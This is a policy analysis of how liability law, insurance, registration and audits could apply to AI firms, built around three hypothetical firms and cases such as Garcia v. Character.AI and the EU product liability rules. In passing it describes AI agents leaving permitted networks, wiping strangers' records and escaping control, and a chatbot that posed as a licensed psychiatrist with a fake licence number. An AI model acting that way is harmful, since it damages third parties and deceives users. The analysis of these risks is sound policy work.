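On this reasoning, Firm B's agent is a good candidate to be treated as a product, since leaving the permitted network is a malfunction. Whether Firm C's agent is treated as one may depend on what it does. If the agent changes a patient's insulin dose, the patient's lawyer can point to a malfunction, but if it only recommends a dose, Firm C can reply that the complaint is about information. A product claim that Firm A's model explained how to make a weapon would be harder still, because the harm came from the content of the text.

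Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. The court was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, partly because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Another court could decide differently.

The defendants said they owed Sewell no duty because they had no custody of him or special relationship with him. But under Florida law, a duty also arises when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. The court found that releasing the app met that test. Firm B would struggle to deny a duty under the same rule, because harm to strangers' networks is an obvious risk and Firm B sets the agent's limits.

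Garcia and four other families agreed in principle to settle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, before any jury heard the case, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The terms are confidential. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's prediction of Florida law, which other courts need not follow. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the design-based reasoning they had applied to social media.

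States have since brought their own cases. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character.AI as the first chatbot-harm case by a state. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued the company in May, alleging that one chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number.

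### Dividing the blame along the supply chain

Google did not make the Character.AI app, so Garcia needed a legal theory that connected Google to it. One theory was that Google had supplied a component. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and the combination caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model began at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised chips. The court found these allegations enough for the claim to proceed, though Character Technologies' use of similar published technology would not have been enough.

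Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services do not count as substantial help. The court thought Google's services were different because Google offered them only to highly sophisticated customers and had tailored them to the start-up's needs. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of such models, and the court held that this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

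Firm C's model provider is in a much safer position than Google was. It sells the same API to thousands of customers and probably knows little about Firm C's agent. A patient could still argue that the model itself was defective, but a general model that sometimes makes mistakes may not be defective if it comes with a warning about them. The company that published Firm B's model is even less involved in the finished product. In most cases like these, the small firm would be the main defendant.

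When several companies are at fault, a jury usually divides the blame by percentage. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided blame this way between a driver and Tesla for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software. It put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, which therefore owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

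When one company cannot pay its share of the damages, state law decides whether the other defendants must cover the rest. Suppose Firm C's agent gives a patient the wrong dose and the patient's losses are $10 million. A jury puts 50% of the blame on Firm C, 30% on the model provider and 20% on the hospital, but Firm C has only $2 million. In states with several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient receives $7 million. In states with joint and several liability, the patient can collect the missing $3 million from the provider or the hospital. Many states have moved away from the joint rule since the 1980s, and Florida abolished most of it in 2006. A state legislature that wants people harmed by AI to be paid in full could restore the joint rule for AI products without creating a new safety duty.

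### The EU's new rules on defective products

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the EU has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness.

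The directive covers the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market also counts as its maker. The test is whether the change creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, with no minimum amount of compute. Firm B could therefore be a maker under the directive even though it falls far below the one-third threshold in the AI Act guidelines. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

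Small software firms get one concession. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim damages from that firm, and the agreement is binding. The firm must have fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or total assets, so Firm B, with 60 staff, does not qualify. An injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

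The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help a claimant. In technically very complex cases, a claimant who shows that a defect was likely can get a similar presumption.

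However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A patient injured by Firm C's agent could claim, but a bank customer who lost money because of the agent's mistake could not, and neither could the company whose records Firm B's agent wiped.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help such claimants. The directive would have applied to negligence claims, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's carelessness had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore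 still depend on 27 sets of national law.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers of any size. A developer would owe damages for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. It would be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care. A product that broke an applicable safety statute would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour.

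The bill defines harm more broadly than the EU does, because it includes financial and reputational injury. But it lists only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and individuals as able to sue. That leaves out the company whose records Firm B's agent wiped, although the bill's headings mention harm to businesses. If the sponsors want companies to be able to sue, they should add companies to the list.

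The bill's treatment of modified models also needs work. A deployer, meaning a person who uses or operates an AI system, would become liable as a developer by substantially modifying the system, but only if the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Anyone who publishes a model's weights expects others to fine-tune them, so Firm B could argue that its changes do not make it a developer. A court would probably still treat Firm B as one, because the bill also covers anyone who designs or produces an AI system. A drafter could remove the doubt by dropping the condition about what the original developer anticipated.

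Two of the bill's provisions would matter a great deal to Firm C. One would void any contract term that unreasonably limits a developer's liability, so a model provider could no longer rely on the damages cap in its standard terms. Under the other, the deployer could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital considering Firm C's agent would then have a strong reason to check Firm C's finances and insurance, and a reason to buy from a bigger company instead.

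Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took a similar approach in a discussion draft released in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, treat deployers who substantially modify a system as developers, and ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. It would also add a duty of care for chatbots. Under an earlier version, summarized in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the Federal Trade Commission would write rules on minimum reasonable safeguards. The summary gives no size threshold for the duty of care, but describes it as a duty to prevent harm to users, which leaves out strangers like the company in Firm B's case.

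Later proposals responded to the hacking incidents of 2026. Hawley announced a bill in September that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. If Firm B failed to think of a test that any competent firm would have run, it might well escape liability under this standard. The law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing that existing state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI agents, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

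In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Its focus on third parties fits the case of Firm B, whose most likely victims are not its customers. Democrats are preparing more bills on company liability for the new Congress (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

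Congress could also reduce liability by overriding state law without putting much in its place. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft that Reuters described in September combined a duty of care for AI firms with a clause overriding state AI laws. If the clause covered state tort claims, the outcome for victims would depend on whether they could sue under the federal duty themselves or only an agency could enforce it.

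Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation, would leave most of the work of assigning liability to state courts. In his draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), he asks them to consider how a developer distributed its model and who had "material control" when the harm happened. Material control means both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in that setting. These factors would usually favour holding Firm B liable rather than a company that published weights. With Firm C's agent, both Firm C and its model provider might have material control. The draft creates no new claim or defence, so judges could decide how much weight to give these factors.

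### The Illinois shield for frontier developers

Some legislators would protect developers from lawsuits. In February 2026 Illinois senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which OpenAI supported. The bill would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it before release, and publish a transparency report. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that the model carries out without meaningful human intervention.

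The bill covers only developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations or cost over $100 million in compute. Firm A would therefore remain fully liable for a disaster, while a much larger, equally careless competitor could escape liability. If Firm B fine-tuned a frontier company's open model and the result caused a billion-dollar cyberattack, victims might be able to recover damages only from Firm B, which earns $15 million a year, and not from the frontier company.

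Experts told Fortune (2026) that Illinois bill SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

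| Change | Who can make it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat AI software as a product under state law | A state's highest court or its legislature | Trial-level rulings such as *Garcia*; no settled national rule |
| Make solvent defendants cover an insolvent firm's share | State legislatures | Varies by state |
| Create a federal claim for harm from AI | Congress | AI LEAD Act pending, and lapses on 3 January 2027 |
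| Shield frontier developers in Illinois | The Illinois legislature and governor | SB 3444 back in committee |
| Make AI developers strictly liable to individuals in the EU | Already EU law; national legislatures must carry it out | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Ease negligence claims across the EU | The Commission proposes; Parliament and member states decide | Proposal withdrawn |

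### The judgment-proof problem

All these rules depend on the firm being able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when it can't. Suppose a firm has $30 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. It could halve that chance by spending $2 million a year on testing and security.

| | Without the spending | With it | Yearly gain |
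|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to society | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected loss to the firm, which can lose only $30 million | $0.3 million | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |

The firm ought to take a precaution that costs $2 million and gains society $2.5 million, but it won't, because it would save only $0.15 million itself. The firm would need at least $400 million at stake for the precaution to pay for itself, because half a percent of $400 million is $2 million.

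These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays for an accident no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, taking proper care would free the firm from liability and save it the whole $0.3 million, which is still far less than $2 million.

Liability gives the firm even less reason to take precautions that would make an accident smaller. Suppose the firm could limit how far its agent spreads, so that an accident would cost $250 million instead of $500 million. Society would again gain $2.5 million a year, but the firm would gain nothing because either accident would bankrupt it.

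Shavell also pointed out that such a firm takes on too much dangerous business. It collects all the revenue from a risky product but pays for only a small part of the harm, so it may sell something that does more harm than good.

A firm may have more to lose than its assets. A start-up's founders and investors usually care about what it might be worth in five years, and a disaster would destroy that value. A firm with $30 million in the bank and a realistic hope of selling itself for $400 million has much more reason to be careful than one with only the $30 million to lose. This effect is weakest when a company is already failing.

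### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology and rehired its founders. Garcia's complaint alleged that this deal left behind "a shell of a company".

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational problems. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to NDTV Profit's *How A $1 Billion 'Emotional AI' Startup Collapsed in Just Three Years*. In early December it announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, would buy the app and business for just over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million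 cash*. Disney would pay another $20 million for a technology licence. A Delaware judge has not yet approved either sale. On 3 December, state attorneys general asked to delay the sale hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

The cash from both sales comes to $44.7 million, less than the lowest estimate of what the company owes. Legal costs and secured lenders are paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what is left with other ordinary creditors. Bankruptcy also pauses most private lawsuits. States can usually continue their cases, but they cannot collect money judgments outside the bankruptcy. A buyer in this kind of sale generally takes the business free of most old debts, so a family that comes forward later may find that the app is still running and the company that harmed their child has no money.

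Lawsuits were only part of the reason for the collapse. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the cash from both sales would have covered about five months of losses. The amount it spent on settlements is not public, and Google's share is confidential.

Liability also had some deterrent effect. Garcia sued in October 2024, and in 2025 Character.AI banned teenagers from chatting with its bots, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Regulators and bad publicity were also putting pressure on the company, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change. But the ban came after children had been hurt, and while the company still had a business to protect.

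### Compulsory insurance

A legislature can require a firm to carry insurance for the harm it may cause. Victims can then collect from the insurer, and firms have a reason to be careful if the insurer charges careful firms less. The usual precedents are nuclear power and driving, where compulsory insurance works quite differently.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a US nuclear power reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. The shared fund gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. It works because there are under a hundred reactors, most of which belong to large utilities. Firms like Firm B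 would be too poor to cover one another's losses.

Many US states require only $25,000 to $30,000 of car insurance for one person's injuries, and about one driver in seven still has none. Insurers can price the risk because accidents are frequent and their records go back decades.

There is good evidence that such insurance can make small businesses safer. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks, many of them at petrol stations. After one state ended a government fund that paid for cleaning up leaks, and owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk, leaks fell by more than 20%. But insurers could observe a tank's age and type, while nobody yet knows which features of an AI agent predict an accident.

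Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Firm B's ordinary business policy therefore might not pay if its agent attacked a stranger. But some insurers, such as the specialist firm Armilla, have begun to sell cover for AI failures, and Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of some AI systems since 2018. Compulsory insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell it, so a law requiring it should let a regulator adjust the required amount or accept another form of security.

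Insurers also dislike losses that happen all at once. A fault in one popular model could cause accidents at hundreds of firms in the same week, whereas car accidents are mostly unrelated to one another.

The amount of cover matters as much as the duty to buy it. If the firm in Shavell's problem had $370 million of insurance as well as its own $30 million, it would break even on the precaution. An insurer that charged only the expected loss would set the premium at $3.7 million a year, or half that if the firm took the precaution. Taking it would save the firm $1.85 million in premiums and $0.15 million in its own expected losses, which together equal the $2 million cost of the precaution. But a $3.7 million premium is 12% of the firm's assets, and a real insurer would charge more.

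With $50 million of cover, the premium would be $0.5 million, and taking the precaution would cut it by only $0.25 million, so the firm would again skip the precaution. The insurer would not insist on the precaution either, because it too would lose only a small part of the $500 million. Insurance that a small firm can afford is useful for accidents costing up to tens of millions of dollars, such as most of those that Firm B's or Firm C's agent might cause. It does little about a catastrophe, so a legislature would have to require the precaution directly.

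Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice cover or set money aside. A similar rule could require Firm B to carry $10 million of cover that expressly includes damage to strangers' networks and data. A hospital or bank could demand the same from Firm C by contract.

### Financial reserves

A firm can instead set money aside or obtain a guarantee from a bank. US rules require operators of hazardous-waste sites to show that they can pay at least $1 million for a sudden accident, using insurance, a guarantee or proof of their own financial strength.

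Reserves suit firms that insurers will not cover, but they are expensive because a firm cannot spend the locked-up money on engineers. Firm B could perhaps set aside $1 million, about 7% of its annual revenue, but no start-up could set aside $370 million. Reserves also don't bring in an outsider to check the firm's safety. They do keep some money out of reach of the owners, who might otherwise withdraw it before the claims arrive.

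Courts rarely let victims pursue a company's owners personally. In *Garcia*, the Florida court explained that owners are personally liable only if they dominated the company so completely that it had no real independence, and used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose that caused the injury. The court did not decide whether the founders' conduct was enough to give Florida courts jurisdiction over them.

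### Liability for the upstream developer

A legislature could make the upstream developer pay any damages the downstream firm cannot. A model provider with billions of dollars would face the full $500 million in Shavell's example, so the precaution would be worth $2.5 million a year to it. The provider could require the small firm to spend the $2 million as a condition of access, or lower its prices to help the firm pay for the precaution.

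This works only if the provider can see what its customer is doing. Firm C's provider can monitor Firm C's requests, ask for test results and close the account. It might also decide that a customer paying $100,000 a year is not worth the risk, and refuse to serve any small firms in medicine or finance. A cap on the provider's share, or a defence for providers that checked their customers properly, would make that less likely.

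The company that published Firm B's model cannot monitor Firm B or charge it for the risk. If the company had to pay for every misuse of its weights, it would probably stop publishing them. A fairer rule would make it liable only for releasing a model with a dangerous ability that it found, or should have found, in its own testing. This rule would not help Firm A's victims, because Firm A has no upstream developer.

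### Safe harbors for firms that meet a standard

A safe harbor protects a firm from some liability if it meets a set standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, for example, gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. What the programme must include depends partly on the company's size and resources. The company has to prove that it complied, which is much stricter than having to publish a plan, as SB 3444 would require.

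A safe harbor is worth only as much as the liability it removes. For the firm with $30 million in assets, complete immunity from the $500 million accident is worth at most $0.3 million a year, which is too little to persuade it to meet a standard that costs $2 million. A company with $5 billion in assets would save up to $5 million a year. Safe harbors therefore appeal most to large companies, which already have the strongest reasons to be careful.

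The offer is more attractive to a small firm when it covers everyday risks. Firm B might gladly follow a testing standard if doing so spared it from defending its methods in court after each accident. But AI safety has no settled standards like those in data security, and if a legislature grants immunity for following a poor one, victims will bear the cost.

Under the federal SAFETY Act of 2002, companies that sell approved anti-terrorism products must carry an amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security sets, and they owe no more than that amount after a terrorist attack. A legislature could offer Firm B a similar bargain, with a cap on liability in return for insurance and regular tests of its agent. Victims would lose little from the cap, since Firm B could not have paid more anyway, and they could collect the insurance money.

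## Checking compliance and spotting failure

An authority cannot enforce a duty to test an agent or carry insurance against a firm it has never heard of. California officials can learn the names of the largest developers from the news, but Firm B, which has 60 staff and sells to other businesses, may never appear there. If a statute covers only sellers of hacking agents, one official could probably find most of them by reading advertisements. But a statute that covers all software that makes decisions in hospitals and banks may apply to thousands of firms, and those that think they are exempt will not come forward.

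### Registration

The best working model is California's register of data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with. Brokers must register every January and pay a fee. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) runs the register and can subpoena records. On 1 September, CalPrivacy (2026) announced a $36,400 fine for SalesIntel Research, a Virginia company that missed the 2025 deadline. It has brought more than a dozen similar cases. Brokers also owe a fine for each day that wrong information stays in the register, according to CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026).

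The register itself is cheap to run. *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026) shows that the registry fund paid for four of the agency's 53 authorised positions in the year to June 2026. Those four cost $707,000, and other running costs were $116,000. Most of the fund went on contracts for an online system that lets people tell every broker to delete their data, and an AI register would not need that system. Without it, the cost was about $1,500 per registered broker. Enforcement costs more. The agency asked for $1.6 million to add six enforcement posts. By August its total budget had reached $19.7 million, with nine new positions, according to Chitambira.

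A high registration fee can encourage firms to hide. WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026) reports that the agency raised its fee from $6,000 to $9,500 in August. At that price, a broker expecting a fine like SalesIntel's would save money by hiding if it put its yearly chance of getting caught below about one in four. Firm B should pay a low fee and face a high fine for failing to file. New York's new AI office can charge a large frontier developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for not filing its disclosure statement (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). At that rate, a year without filing would cost Firm B $365,000, or 2.4% of its revenue.

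An agency needs a statute to require registration. The Federal Trade Commission can already compel companies to answer questions, but it has to know which companies to ask.

### Reports from cloud and model providers

Cloud companies know who rents their chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that regulators could use their billing records now, because the records already show chip type, hours used and power drawn. In published tests, software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to hide what they are doing. Billing records also don't cover chips that a firm owns itself.

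Cloud reports would help find Firm A, whose training run would occupy at least 8,000 chips. The reporting threshold would have to be lower than the one in President Biden's 2023 order, which applied to clusters of roughly 50,000 of the best chips then on sale. The reports would be less useful for finding Firm B, whose fine-tuning run of 2 × 10^23 operations would need only about 40 chips by the same arithmetic. Reporting every customer that rents 40 chips would overwhelm the authority with the names of universities and drug companies.

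The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the legal obstacle to regular reports from companies that sell computing to the public. It generally bars them from giving customers' records to a government without legal process or the customer's consent. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as names and means of payment, but fuller records usually require a court order. Congress could create an exception for regular reports. A state could require AI developers to consent when they register, but that would not help it find developers that never register.

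No US agency has run such a scheme, so there is no budget to compare. The 2023 order would have made cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Ansari treats the order as proof that reporting is workable, but this overstates the evidence because the Commerce Department never finished the rules.

Model providers could name the customers that use their models for patient care or payments, which would reveal Firm C. Banks would be easier to identify because they must already tell their regulator about certain suppliers within 30 days. No provider can name Firm B because it downloaded its model.

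### Incident reports and complaints

A firm that does not know the law covers it will not report its own incidents, so an authority also needs reports from victims. New York's office must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A stranger whose records were wiped by Firm B's agent could report the incident, provided they could tell whose agent had broken in. A statute could require hacking agents to identify themselves in their network traffic, as some legitimate scanning services already do.

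The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting channel. In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend California's incident reports to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, for which the governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). Most of that money is for grants, mainly disaster aid, so the total doesn't show how many staff could assess a report about an escaped agent.

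Complaints are the cheapest source of information about compliance, but usually the worst. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question.

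The department had received few complaints by June 2025. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Violations may have gone unreported, because applicants can rarely tell that software caused a rejection. A bank customer would have the same trouble tracing a wrong payment to Firm C.

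### Inspections

An authority that waits for complaints needs little extra power, but one that checks firms at random must be able to demand documents without first suspecting a violation. The sources disagree about whether New York City's department has that power. Wright and colleagues (2024) argue in *Null Compliance* that the law doesn't let the department investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that state auditors think the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. A new statute should include a sentence that says whether the authority has this power. Inspectors would generally need a warrant to enter Firm B's office without its consent, because the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors do.

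| Source | Legal power needed | Comparable staff and money | Firms it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A statute, with fines for silence | Four staff and $823,000 a year for about 550 data brokers | B and C, if they accept that the law covers them |
| Cloud and model providers | An act of Congress for regular reports; a subpoena for one account | No scheme in operation | A, and C through its model provider |
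| Incident reports | A statute defining incidents | A small part of a 1,914-person emergency office | B, if victims can report too |
| Complaints | General enforcement powers | New York City added no money | Few |
| Inspections | Power to demand documents without a complaint | Six enforcement posts for $1.6 million | None; it checks firms already known |

### Firms that decide they are not covered

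About five months after New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for evidence of compliance. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or "substantially assist" it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

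This is the null compliance that Bommasani and colleagues warn about. Some of the silent employers may have used no such tool, or notified applicants by email. Others had a financial reason to stay quiet, because a published audit that showed bias could lead to a discrimination claim larger than the city's fines. Those fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a continuing violation.

In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. All 32 companies had published audits, so neither figure covers employers that had published none. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations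 in full and one in part, but refused to look for violations that no one had complained about.

California's data broker register gives some grounds for optimism. In April 2025 Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) compared several state registers and identified 750 brokers, of which 291 had not registered in California. Some of those may not have been required to, since state definitions differ. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, formed an enforcement team in November 2025. At least 540 brokers had registered by December (Bloomberg Law's *Big Data Broker Fines Coming, CalPrivacy Warns* (2025)), and more than 575 had joined the deletion system by late February (Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Sees Surge in Data Broker Sign-Ups* (2026)). The team doesn't account for all of the increase, because nearly 100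 brokers had signed up in the spring of 2025, before it existed. In May 2026 its head still doubted that every broker had registered, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026).

An authority can spot this failure by comparing its register with a list it compiles independently, using advertisements, trade-fair exhibitors and other states' registers. The statute can also require any firm whose product matches a plain description, such as "software sold to break into computer systems", to either register or file a page explaining why it is exempt. Doing neither would be a violation. Officials could then check a sample of the explanations.

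### Auditors who are too few or too close to their clients

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find under the New York City law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors, three of whom produced 56% of the reports. Some audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which don't show how a tool treats real people. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for any tool still in use.

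Vague rules were part of the trouble. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor marked tools as having "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Still, 53% of the audits found at least one group advancing at less than four-fifths the rate of another, the usual warning level, so auditors paid by their clients did publish unwelcome figures. The true share may be higher, because an employer with a bad result could withhold the report.

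The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI authority could copy all three changes, but the FRONTIER Act would only license auditing bodies and let the government revoke their licences.

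Whether there are enough auditors depends on how many firms the law covers. If 60 sellers of hacking agents each needed an audit every three years, auditors would have to do 20 a year, fewer than New York City's bias auditors managed. But a bias audit is mostly arithmetic on hiring records, while testing a hacking agent takes people who can build a realistic network and watch the agent attack it. Long waits for an audit, or a market dominated by two or three audit firms, would show that there were too few auditors.

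### Split training runs and foreign models

A developer can hide the size of a training run by renting chips from several cloud companies, none of which sees the whole run. Ansari describes a proposal for each company to count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without reading the customer's data. This would detect a split run only if one body added up the companies' counts.

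Splitting a large run is still hard because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) over ordinary internet connections, and the record has probably risen since. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost as much as Firm A, to train a model with 405 billion parameters. An authority should look closely at any developer whose bills show more computing than it declared, or whose model scores far above others trained with the same declared amount of computing.

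A simpler way to avoid the rules is to use a foreign open-weight model. Suppose a state requires upstream developers to test how easily others can remove their models' safeguards and to publish the results. American developers comply, but a Chinese company that only posts weights online does not. If Firm B's own duties depend on whether the original model was regulated, as Williams and colleagues suggest, Firm B can avoid them by switching to the Chinese model.

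The state can remove that advantage by attaching the duty to Firm B's product and requiring any firm that starts from a model without published tests to run the tests itself. A firm might lie about which model it started from, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an inspector with a copy of the firm's weights could match them to a published model. This check would not catch distillation, which produces new weights.

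Firms also choose Chinese models for price and quality, so a rise in their use would not prove evasion. A fairer test is whether firms the law covers switch to them faster than similar firms outside it. Switching also has drawbacks, since Chinese models trail American ones and federal buyers restrict or disfavour some of them.

### Small firms that give up

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and is the best-studied example of a technology rule with high fixed costs. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that the law cut the profits of firms serving European customers by 8% on average, with small technology companies losing almost twice that and large ones relatively unaffected. Other estimates are much lower, including the 2.1% fall for technology firms in the review discussed earlier. *GDPR and the Lost Generation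 of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half.

Some of the damage faded quickly. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect, and that large suppliers gained share. Both changes had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

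These results are a strong reason not to cover every AI firm, since the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data. They are less relevant to a rule for a few dozen sellers of hacking agents. California's $9,500 broker fee would be 0.06% of Firm B's revenue, but over 3% for a start-up with $300,000 in revenue.

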